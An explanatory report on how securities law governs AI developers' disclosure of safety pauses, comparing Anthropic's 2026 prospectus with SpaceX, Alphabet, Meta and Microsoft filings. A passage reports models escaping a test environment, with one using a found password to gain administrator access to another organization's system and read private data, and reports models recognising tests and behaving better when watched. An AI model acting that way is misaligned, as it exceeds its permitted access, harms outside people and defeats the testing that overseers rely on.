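The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that a warning about purely future risks can mislead investors if some of them have already come about. Google had found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could harm the business. In two quarterly reports filed after the discovery, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, even though Google had fixed the flaw by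 then. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data improperly. Facebook argued that nobody yet knew whether the episode would damage its business. The majority held that the warning could mislead anyway, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented in part, thought a reasonable reader would not take such a warning to mean that no misuse had occurred.

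The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and held oral argument in November 2024. Later that month it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case, and did not rule on the question. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it does not bind courts outside that circuit. The Sixth Circuit took a view more favorable to companies in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*, an unpublished 2015 decision that treated risk factors as warnings about the future rather than descriptions of the present. In both *Alphabet* and *Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit decided whether shareholders had alleged enough for their claims to proceed, not whether the companies had committed fraud.

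For an AI developer based in California, the practical lesson is fairly simple. Suppose a company stopped training two unreleased models for three weeks in August because of a safety incident. In October its lawyers draft this invented risk factor:

"We may pause the training of our models if we identify safety concerns."

Every word is true, but a reader could conclude that the company has never had to pause. A safer version would be:

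"In August we stopped training two unreleased models for three weeks after a safety incident. We may pause training again, and a longer pause could delay products and reduce our revenue."

Anthropic faced this drafting problem in October 2026, because it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The company does not have to list every interruption. Leaving out an afternoon's pause in a small experiment, for example, is unlikely to mislead anyone. But a pause can matter to investors even if it cost little at the time, because they can learn from it how readily managers will stop work and what sort of incident makes them do so.

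### Liability for the prospectus

The wording matters more in a prospectus than in most other documents because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep other statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or, in most cases, that they read the document.

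The company has almost no defense if the statement was materially wrong, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, so they have their own reason to ask about safety tests and planned pauses before the sale.

Section 11 liability depends on the facts on the day the registration takes effect. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November 2026, and Amodei announced the delay in training twelve days later. A decision made after the 18th could not make the prospectus false retroactively. Buyers would have a much better claim if a company's managers had already planned a material delay by the effective date and left it out of the prospectus. The date of an announcement alone does not show when managers began planning.

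Section 11 also limits damages. An investor's loss is measured from the price paid or the offer price, whichever is lower, and Anthropic's offer price was $83. While the shares trade above that, buyers who still hold them can recover essentially nothing under this section, even if they paid more on the market and have lost money. A company can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misstatement or omission caused its share price to fall.

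The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for predictions. A listed company that forecasts a spring release can usually avoid liability if it identifies the forecast as such and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Companies often give those warnings in their risk factors, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. But the Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it would not protect the same forecast in a company's first prospectus.

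Courts can still apply an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings next to a prediction may keep it from being misleading. Neither protection covers false statements about the past or present. If a company falsely claims that it has never delayed a model for safety reasons, a warning that future releases might be late does not protect that claim.

Securities law treats statements of opinion differently from statements of fact. AI developers often have to state opinions such as "we believe the model is safe", because no test can prove that it is. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later brought claims alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement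 merely because it turns out to be wrong.

An opinion can still create liability if the company does not hold it, or if the statement includes a false fact, as in "we believe the model is safe because it passed every test" when it failed two of them. The company may also leave out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Investors who read that a developer believes its model is safe will assume that it ran serious tests. If it ran none, or released the model over the objections of its own safety team, the statement could mislead even if the chief executive sincerely believed it.

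The Court did not require companies to report every dissenting view. Its example was a junior lawyer who has doubts about a contract that six more senior colleagues have approved. A single engineer's unease about a model probably wouldn't have to be disclosed either. The question is harder when a company believes its model is just below a capability threshold and outside reviewers think it may already be above it. A careful drafter would then mention the disagreement, or at least explain how uncertain the measurement is.

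### Quarterly and annual reports

A listed company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Each quarterly report must disclose material changes to the risk factors in the last annual report. It must also include enough analysis for readers to assess material changes in the company's finances since the end of the previous year, according to FindLaw's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. A developer that pauses training between reports must therefore check whether its earlier warnings are still accurate. Shareholders sued Alphabet over quarterly reports that repeatedly said its risk factors had not materially changed.

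The SEC may stop requiring some companies to make these updates. In May 2026 it proposed dividing companies into two main groups and letting the smaller or newer ones disclose less. Every newly listed company would count as a "non-accelerated filer" for at least five years, whatever its size. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* notes that such a company could leave risk factors out of its annual and quarterly reports. The prospectus would still need them. If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, Anthropic could stop updating its risk factors until about the end of 2031.

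The SEC accepts that investors would lose some information. In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), it argues that lighter duties would encourage more companies to list, and that investors would still get what they need from the MD&A and other remaining requirements. The non-accelerated group would include an estimated 81 percent of public companies but only 6.5 percent of the market value held by outside investors. Those figures cover companies listed before the proposal, so they don't account for a newcomer as large as Anthropic. The SEC asked the public whether the largest new companies need five years.

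The MD&A would not fill the gap completely. It covers uncertainties that managers know about and consider reasonably likely to matter, so a 10 percent chance of a delay might appear nowhere in the company's reports. But many companies would probably keep their risk factors voluntarily, because the warnings help protect their forecasts from lawsuits.

The SEC also proposed in May to let companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that this would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients, according to *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026). A&O Shearman expected final rules on some of the SEC's major proposals in early 2027.

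### Whether a company must announce a new pause at once

Companies file Form 8-K between their regular reports, usually within four business days of an event on the SEC's list. The list includes signing or ending a major contract, replacing senior executives, writing down an important asset and suffering a material cybersecurity incident. It does not include delaying a product or stopping the training of a model.

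A pause might coincide with an event on the list. If the developer cancelled a major data-center contract, or discovered that someone had stolen a model's weights, it would probably have to file the form. The report would concern the contract or the theft, although readers might learn of the pause from it. A company can also file the form voluntarily to report news it considers important.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors argued that Item 303 required Macquarie to discuss a known threat to one of its businesses, which stored a type of heavy fuel oil whose use international shipping rules were about to restrict. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. They must show that the omission made something the company said misleading.

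The opinion compares a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second has told a half-truth. A developer that says nothing about a pause is like the first child, but one that tells analysts its next model is "on schedule" after deciding to postpone it has made a false or misleading statement.

After *Macquarie*, companies must still make the disclosures the rules require, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303. The ruling also does not limit claims under Section 11, which expressly covers material facts that a company was required to include in its registration statement but left out. Failing to mention an expected pause could therefore expose a company to investor lawsuits if the omission is in a prospectus but not, taken alone, if it is in a later quarterly report.

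Nasdaq's rules come closest to requiring an immediate announcement. Listed companies must promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares or influence investors' decisions. They can wait in unusual circumstances, for example if they can keep the news confidential and early disclosure would damage a legitimate aim. A developer still repairing a security weakness might have a good reason to wait a few days. Nasdaq can halt trading in a company's shares or delist them, but investors generally cannot sue a company for breaking the exchange's rules.

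Other rules make a material pause hard to keep secret for long. Executives who know about it must not trade the company's shares until the public knows too. If the company deliberately tells selected investors or analysts, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") requires it to tell the public at the same time. Dealers generally have to make the prospectus available to buyers for the first 25 days after an exchange-listed IPO, so a pause within that period, such as the one Anthropic announced on 30 November, may require the company to supplement it.

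Suppose the invented developer decides on 20 August, just after filing its second-quarter report, to postpone its main model by three months. Form 8-K does not require it to announce the delay, but Nasdaq's rule probably does, because the delay would cost a twelfth of the year's revenue. If the company wrongly treats the delay as immaterial and says nothing, investors might first read about it in the next quarterly report, in mid-November. If the company reported half-yearly, they might wait until the annual report at the end of March. A short interruption to an experimental model might never require an announcement.

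## What Anthropic's prospectus told investors

In the risk factors of the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had already held back some of its work for safety reasons. It had delayed training a new base model for more than a month. It had also suspended some tests and paused some training after its models got into other organizations' computer systems. It described most other delays, restrictions and withdrawals only as possibilities.

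### The postponed base model

Pretraining produces a base model, which Anthropic trains further to make products it can sell, so a delay in pretraining can push back every product built on that model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters report on the filing, put the delay at more than a month. Anthropic said it delayed training because it wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and the company's other intellectual property. It warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

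The report used "halts" and "paused" in its headline and opening, but later said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining. The company therefore probably postponed the start of training rather than interrupting it partway through. A late start is usually cheaper than an interruption because managers can plan other uses for the reserved chips.

The stated reason for the delay makes sense on safety grounds, because someone who copied the weights of an advanced model could run it without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. But theft would also hurt Anthropic commercially, because a rival could get the results of expensive training for free. A shareholder with no interest in AI safety might have approved of the delay for that reason alone. The delay is therefore only modest evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would give up to protect people outside the company.

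Anthropic's safety policy probably did not require the delay. Its explicit duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and a week after the filing the company was still telling investors only that it might soon meet the relevant definition. The policy calls for certain security measures but has no explicit rule that pretraining must wait for them. Reuters attributed the delay to security concerns and did not mention any obligation under the policy. Managers most likely used their discretion under the policy to pause.

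It is less clear whether this was the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, so it moved pretraining from November to January. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

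Both accounts concern the pretraining of a new model and the theft of weights, and "more than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", so they may describe the same delay. Anthropic may have decided by late October to move the November start, mentioned this in the prospectus, and given the dates later. But Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and the filing described a delay that Anthropic had already made, so the November announcement could instead have been about an extension of that delay or a separate one.

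The number of delays matters to people who bought shares in the offering. If there was only one, they had some warning before they paid, and Amodei's essay mainly added the dates and a fuller explanation. If there were two, Anthropic postponed pretraining twice within a few months, and buyers learned of the second delay only after trading had begun. The model's name or the original start date would probably have shown whether there were one or two, but the Reuters report gives neither.

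### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's other disclosed pauses followed accidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had arranged the tests with an outside partner and given instructions to disable internet access, but an error left the testing environment connected. Four models reached real computer systems outside it, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

In one case, an early version of a model kept working on a task it could not complete. It found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed some settings and accessed one person's private data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight or coordinate with each other.

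Afterwards Anthropic suspended certain pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. NDTV does not report how long either interruption lasted. They appear to be part of the pause that Nolan described, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. If so, the filing described the pause more narrowly than the press did, since it mentioned only some tests and environments.

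In this part of the prospectus, Anthropic largely avoided the hypothetical wording that caused trouble for Alphabet and Facebook. It described the accident and its response, rather than saying only that its models "may" reach outside systems during testing and that it "may" pause training as a result. It did not name the organizations whose systems the models had entered, so investors could not easily judge whether any of them might sue or stop doing business with the company.

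### Delays and withdrawals that might follow

Anthropic's warnings about the future are spread across a long risk section. The table compares the main ones with the two disclosures of past events.

| Subject | Event | Harm | How Anthropic presents it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Delay of more than a month in pretraining | Later revenue and ground lost to competitors | Past fact | NDTV |
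| Tests and reinforcement learning | Suspension after models reached outside systems | Unauthorized access, including to one person's data | Past fact | NDTV |
| Safety measures | Safety work holds back new abilities | Slower "capability gains relative to competitors" | Possibility | Yeni Şafak |
| Models already on sale | Discovery of an unexpected ability after release | Safety incidents, or the expense of withdrawing or changing the model | Need that may arise | The New Republic |
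| Speed of development | Models improve too fast for adequate safeguards | Safety incidents, action by regulators and damage to reputation | Possibility | Boston 25 News |

In these passages, Anthropic tells investors that it has postponed work and might do so again, but it does not present a delay as a duty or identify any test result that would require one. This fairly accurately reflects a policy that now leaves most such decisions to managers. The closest Anthropic comes to a firm promise is on testing. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws partly on Politico, the company committed to keep testing its models before release, but said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would succeed or that other developers would adopt similar ones.

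The harm described in the passage on safety measures is purely competitive, so Anthropic would largely escape it if every developer slowed down equally. The statement that these measures "could slow" its progress might have been misleading by itself, because Anthropic had already accepted a delay of more than a month. Investors who also read about the base model would know that such a delay had already happened.

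When Anthropic makes the judgement calls about releases that it described to investors, it might hold back a safe model and lose sales with no safety benefit, or release a dangerous one and face the consequences later.

Tests may not prevent the second kind of mistake. Wang and Soni reported that in the confidential draft Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic warned that its models might be aware of being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognizes a test might behave better than with real customers. Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that it might discover these abilities only after they had caused significant safety incidents.

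The public filing extends this to products already on the market. Anthropic warned that it might need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic. The quoted passage does not identify what would create that need, which might be the safety policy, a regulator, a contract or the damage from keeping a faulty product on sale. The effect on revenue would depend on the remedy. Modifying a model might barely interrupt customers' service, whereas withdrawing it could leave them without a model their own products depend on.

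Anthropic's "trusted access programs" for restricted releases help only if the company recognizes a dangerous ability before general release, because after that the ability is already available to everyone.

Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely, as quoted by Boston 25 News. Under Anthropic's 2023 pledge, unfinished safeguards would have meant a delay. The harms listed here are instead what one would expect if development continued without them. Anthropic separately warned that pauses could cost it revenue, so the passage does not rule out a delay. However, Anthropic presents late safeguards as a risk that shareholders must bear, rather than one the policy would prevent.

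David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". He sees this as a governance problem that could affect society, rather than an ordinary technology risk.

Governments can also hold back Anthropic's products. The company warned that a serious incident involving any developer's advanced AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models were not at fault. According to Newsbeast, it also told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government procurement.

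Anthropic had already been in a dispute of this kind with the Pentagon, which labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its tools to be used in certain offensive operations. In late June, after months of conflict, the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of its models. A safety commitment that rules out a particular use can therefore lose Anthropic customers and sales even if it doesn't delay a model.

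### Slowing down alone, or with the industry

In September, Amodei had called for AI developers to pace their progress. The only step Anthropic took on by itself then was to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access to a company's internal operations similar to its employees'. Reading the October filing closely, thezvi found the same position, that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry.

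The prospectus gives commercial reasons for this reluctance. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic's draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". A developer on this schedule is already preparing its next model when it releases the current one, so one late model can delay those that follow.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claimed that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic therefore warned investors about moving too slowly and too quickly in the same document. This is common in risk factors, which list dangers without ranking them. Anthropic's case is unusual because either going ahead with a model or waiting would increase one danger and reduce the other.

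The filing's passages on pacing do not rule out Anthropic delaying a model by itself. The company had postponed the new base model to fix security problems, without waiting for its competitors to do anything similar. That is compatible with its refusal to slow down alone, because a delay for security work is much less demanding than a commitment to develop AI at a slower pace. The delay should end when the security work is done.

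Anthropic balanced these warnings with optimism, writing in the draft that it believed reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a "collective responsibility", and that "the market will reward it". This could be true, since a bank or hospital may pay more for a model that it trusts with confidential records, and an accident could drive such customers away. A delay that prevents an accident might therefore protect more revenue than it costs.

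Elsewhere in the draft, however, Anthropic was much less confident, telling investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to Wang and Soni. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

These statements are consistent, because a company can believe that the market will reward safety without knowing when or by how much. But the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research, so investors could not compare the cost with any benefit. The company had separately reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July, but that figure leaves out salaries.

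The claim is also a statement of opinion, because it begins with "we believe". Under *Omnicare*, Anthropic would not be liable merely because the market turned out not to reward safety.

### How the wording changed between June and November

Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June 2026. It then filed five confidential amendments before the document became public, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Neither the June announcement nor Anthropic's (2026) announcement of 26 October mentioned delays or safety policies. Securities rules keep such notices short, and only the October one listed where to obtain the prospectus.

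In the draft that Reuters saw in September, the risk section took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with 48 pages about Anthropic's business. In the public filing in October, it took up 93 of 335 pages by the Associated Press' count, or about 94 by Reuters'. The rest of the document grew faster, so the share devoted to risk fell slightly, from about 31 percent to 28 percent.

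Reuters prominently covered the postponed base model and the escaped models in its October report, but its September report on the draft covered neither. This suggests that Anthropic added the disclosures in between, or at least made them more prominent. It isn't proof, because the two articles had different subjects and neither tried to list every risk factor.

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Its cover is almost the same as the October version's. The risk factors now start on page 27 instead of page 26, and both covers mention the company's commitment to AI safety without mentioning delays.

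The amendment mainly added third-quarter financial results. The National Law Review noted that the June figures would have become too old under SEC rules on 13 November. Anthropic also added a passage that names the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted the company as telling investors that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

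According to UA.News, Anthropic said in the amendment that it had not always noticed promptly when the development of its models sped up, and that it might fail to notice again. This matters because a dramatic acceleration can trigger the policy's duties to delay. If Anthropic recognizes the acceleration late, investors will also learn late that a delay has become more likely.

Anthropic also told investors that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new generations of advanced models without meaningful human oversight. This limits the plan to use AI to build better AI, because human researchers would have to follow the system's work and approve important steps, which takes time. A competitor that accepted less oversight might move faster.

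Three days after the amendment, METR published its review of Anthropic's development. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on how the company measured up to its safety policy.

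In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic replaced its warning that it might meet the definition with a statement, quoted by Zinner, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Companies should update hypothetical wording in this way. "May imminently meet" was defensible on 2 November if Anthropic had not yet decided. Once it had, the same words would have misled readers, and the registration was due to take effect within days.

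Meeting the threshold did not start a compulsory pause for Anthropic's products, but an investor would have to read the policy as well as the prospectus to learn that. Someone who read only the new sentence might take "We have met this threshold" to mean that such a pause was beginning.

It is hard to tell which changes Anthropic made at the SEC's request. In comment letters sent during a review, SEC staff may ask a company to explain a claim, add figures or expand a risk factor, and the company often revises the document in response. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing this correspondence, so Anthropic's would appear on 17 December 2026 at the earliest.

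Until then, outsiders can only compare versions and look for the kinds of change that usually follow a comment. The National Law Review uses this method, but cautions that some revisions reflect new events or management's own choices. That is probably true of the passages on accelerating research, because Anthropic and METR were studying the subject at the time and the wording changed as the company reached its conclusion. The description of the escaped models could have come from an SEC comment or from Anthropic's own decision. SEC staff often request that kind of specific detail, but Anthropic's lawyers also had good reason to include it.

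### The odds, length and cost of a pause

Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for significant safety incidents and for information about testing, monitoring and governance. It also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models. The prospectus did fairly well by that standard. Anthropic described the incidents in detail, admitted weaknesses in its tests, and warned that safety work could slow the company down.

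The quoted passages don't estimate how likely another pause is, how long it might last or how much revenue it would delay. Investors would need those estimates to work out what the safety policy might cost them. The National Law Review found that the prospectus's table of contractual obligations had stayed blank from the first draft until 2 November, when Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion. Most of that was for computing. Much of the cost of a pause depends on these commitments, but the total does not show how much computing power a particular delay would leave unused.

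There are good reasons to leave out forecasts. The rules on risk factors do not require a probability or a dollar amount, and the legal protection for predictions does not cover an initial public offering. An estimate would also be very uncertain, because Anthropic cannot know what its next tests will find. Investors might trust a precise figure more than they should.

This argument is weaker for a delay that has already happened. Anthropic could have given the original and revised dates, who made the decision, and what it did with the reserved chips. An invented version might read:

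"We moved the pretraining of our next base model from September to November to improve the security of our model weights. Our chief executive made this decision, which our safety policy did not require. We used most of the reserved computing power to serve existing customers."

None of those three sentences is a prediction. An investor could learn from them that the delay was voluntary and that Anthropic had kept most of its chips in use, and could then compare the episode with later ones.

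Anthropic might object that such details would help competitors or thieves. McCandlish gave a similar reason for removing material from METR's report, arguing that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of security weaknesses or research methods, but the dates of a delay reveal much less. Amodei published the original month, the new month and the reasons for the change in his essay of 30 November.

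## What other AI developers tell investors

SpaceX is the closest comparison to Anthropic because it also develops advanced AI models and wrote a prospectus in 2026. It told investors that its AI products could arrive late or lose features because of regulators, shortages or the difficulty of absorbing xAI. Its AI risk factors do not mention xAI's safety policy, the Risk Management Framework, or the possibility that xAI might hold back a model because it judged the model too dangerous.

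Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are harder to compare with Anthropic. They went public long ago, so they describe their risks in annual and quarterly reports, and they earn most of their money from products other than AI models.

### SpaceX's reasons for a delay

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and made it the core of an AI segment alongside its rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX's amended prospectus is dated 1 June, eleven days before the shares began trading. xAI was training its Grok 5 model at the time. The closest the prospectus comes to warning of a halt is a statement that new AI laws could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our AI segment's products". The phrase seems to refer at least partly to systems that customers build with Grok, so it is not a clear warning that xAI might decide not to release Grok itself.

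In its prospectus, SpaceX named the European Union's AI Act and two state laws, California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The first public version, in May, already named all three, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a regulator could penalize xAI for breaking its own policy. An investor would need to know the law to work that out from the prospectus.

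The table lists the main ways in which SpaceX said its AI business could suffer a delay, a restriction or a safety failure.

| Cause | Effect described by SpaceX | Who or what would stop the product |
|---|---|---|
| New AI laws | Delayed or halted deployment; features changed, restricted or dropped | Governments |
| Shortages of chips, power or water | Could "impair our ability to train our AI models" | Suppliers and utilities |
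| Integration of xAI | Product delays and technical setbacks | Internal disruption |
| Public alarm about AI | Restrictions or prohibitions on its use | Governments |
| Flaws that testing misses | Claims, investigations, liability and damage to reputation | No stop described |

In discussing testing, SpaceX said it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise. That passage describes only harm that occurs after a flawed product reaches users. SpaceX did not mention that fixing or withholding a model could also cost it money if testing found a serious flaw before release.

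SpaceX warned investors about the risks of selling AI with fewer restrictions. Grok has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and SpaceX said such features could produce explicit or exploitative material, attract lawsuits and regulators, and reduce its sales. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that being cautious might reduce its sales.

SpaceX disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images, including images of children. It also reported an Irish privacy inquiry opened in February 2026 and acknowledged that regulators had cut off its access to certain markets. These passages give investors a fair idea of what regulators might do to Grok, but almost no information about when xAI might restrain it voluntarily.

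SpaceX can describe a safety halt in detail, as it has for its Starship rocket. It told investors that several Starship test flights had led to mishap investigations. After these, the rocket could fly again only once the Federal Aviation Administration had found that the problem did not affect public safety and had approved the repairs. SpaceX added that such actions had already affected how often it could launch and might do so again. No agency had comparable power over Grok in June 2026, so a similar passage about AI would have had to describe a decision by xAI's own managers.

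### Objections to the SpaceX filing

Some investors thought SpaceX's IPO filing left out too much about xAI. SOC Investment Group complained that it did not mention a March post in which Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group also thought that staff departures might require SpaceX to test whether xAI was still worth the value recorded in the accounts.

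The 1 June amendment presents staff turnover partly as a hypothetical risk and partly as fact. SpaceX wrote that its AI initiatives may experience "product delays, technical setbacks, leadership turnover, employee attrition", as if none of these had happened yet. Elsewhere it warned that "continued turnover" could hurt morale, which implies that people had already left, and it acknowledged making personnel changes. A careful reader could work out that xAI had lost staff, but not how many or how senior they were.

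Safety groups raised a different concern while SpaceX was still preparing its prospectus. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, helped write a letter about the combined SpaceX and xAI. He told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board", and argued that this could expose SpaceX to more trouble from regulators. Hedley's group campaigns for stricter practices, so his ranking is not neutral. But his argument would help explain the prospectus, because a developer with a weak safety policy is less likely to stop a model by choice and more likely to have a regulator stop it.

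### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's Google DeepMind has a safety policy that can delay a model's general release until the company accepts a safety case. A delay would probably have only a modest financial effect on Alphabet at first. Alphabet earned more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, according to a copy of its risk factors, *Item 1A. Risk Factors*, and advertisers would not leave Google immediately because a new Gemini model was late. But Google also uses its models in search, so a long delay could eventually drive users and advertisers to a rival.

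The risk section in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) starts on page 9 and covers the whole company in about 14 pages. Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for April to June refers readers back to that section, so in the summer of 2026 investors were still relying largely on warnings written for the 2025 annual report. This is normal and lawful as long as the risks have not materially changed, which was an issue in the Google+ case against Alphabet.

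Meta's published policy is blunter than Google DeepMind's, since it rules out releasing a model that would significantly help to cause a catastrophe. Meta (2026) included a short list of risks in its second-quarter results announcement and referred investors to its quarterly report for details. The item closest to a safety policy is "privacy, safety, security, and content and advertising review and enforcement efforts". Because Meta runs social networks, "safety" here probably refers mostly to harmful posts and advertisements. The list also mentions that governments might restrict access to Meta's products, but not that Meta might withhold one of its own models.

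Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Shareholders could therefore learn of the delay from the press. Meta's first regular report after his remark was the Form 10-Q for July to September, which was due by 9 November. It is not yet clear whether Meta mentioned the delay there.

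Meta would have had to disclose the delay in its risk factors only if the delay materially changed the risks it had already described. One late model might not do that for a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. It would be riskier for Meta to write that it "may" delay AI products for safety reasons without mentioning that it had just done so. The Facebook case, in which Meta was the defendant, concerned that kind of wording.

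### Microsoft and the pauses at OpenAI

A pause at OpenAI could cost Microsoft money, even if Microsoft did not choose it. Microsoft holds a 25 percent stake in OpenAI and has committed $13 billion to it, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-K FY2026* (2026). Microsoft also sells computing power to OpenAI and builds products on its models. A pause could therefore reduce the value of the stake, slow the growth of cloud sales or delay a model Microsoft had planned to use.

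Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for April to June 2026, or $35.3 billion without its investments in OpenAI. The investments thus added about $0.5 billion, or 1.4 percent of profit. The growth rates in the same announcement imply that the investments had reduced profit by roughly $1.6 billion a year earlier. The swing of about $2 billion was only around 6 percent of Microsoft's quarterly profit.

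Suppose, as an invented example, that a pause cost OpenAI $4 billion of profit in one quarter. Microsoft's share would be

0.25 × $4 billion = $1 billion,

or about 2.8 percent of its profit for the quarter to June. The calculation leaves out cloud sales and Microsoft's own AI products, where the losses might be larger and would be harder for outsiders to estimate.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), published in July, covers the year to 30 June. It could have mentioned OpenAI's decision in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it came out before OpenAI's main pauses. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without setting an end date, the Associated Press reported, and then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1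 Astra.

Microsoft's annual report therefore cannot have disclosed those events. As with Meta, any disclosure would be in the quarterly report for July to September. Microsoft had to discuss the pauses there only if they were material to Microsoft, which is a much harder test to meet than being material to OpenAI. The pauses were also public, so investors would have learned little from reading about them in a filing. They would have learned more from a statement of how much Microsoft's sales depend on OpenAI's next model.

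SpaceX is similarly exposed to Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with lower payments in the first two months. A six-week delay in training would not by itself reduce the monthly payment. But after the first three months either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave if a longer slowdown reduced its need for chips.

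SpaceX disclosed these terms and warned that some of its computing customers may depend on outside funding to pay their bills. It did not connect that risk to safety, but a developer that stopped releasing models for safety reasons might find it harder to raise money. Anthropic's safety policy may therefore matter more to SpaceX's shareholders than xAI's does.

### OpenAI's confidential draft

The draft prospectus OpenAI submitted to the SEC was still confidential at the end of November 2026, so what it contains about the company's Preparedness Framework is unknown. OpenAI will generally have to file publicly at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so investors should be able to read the risk factors before deciding whether to buy.

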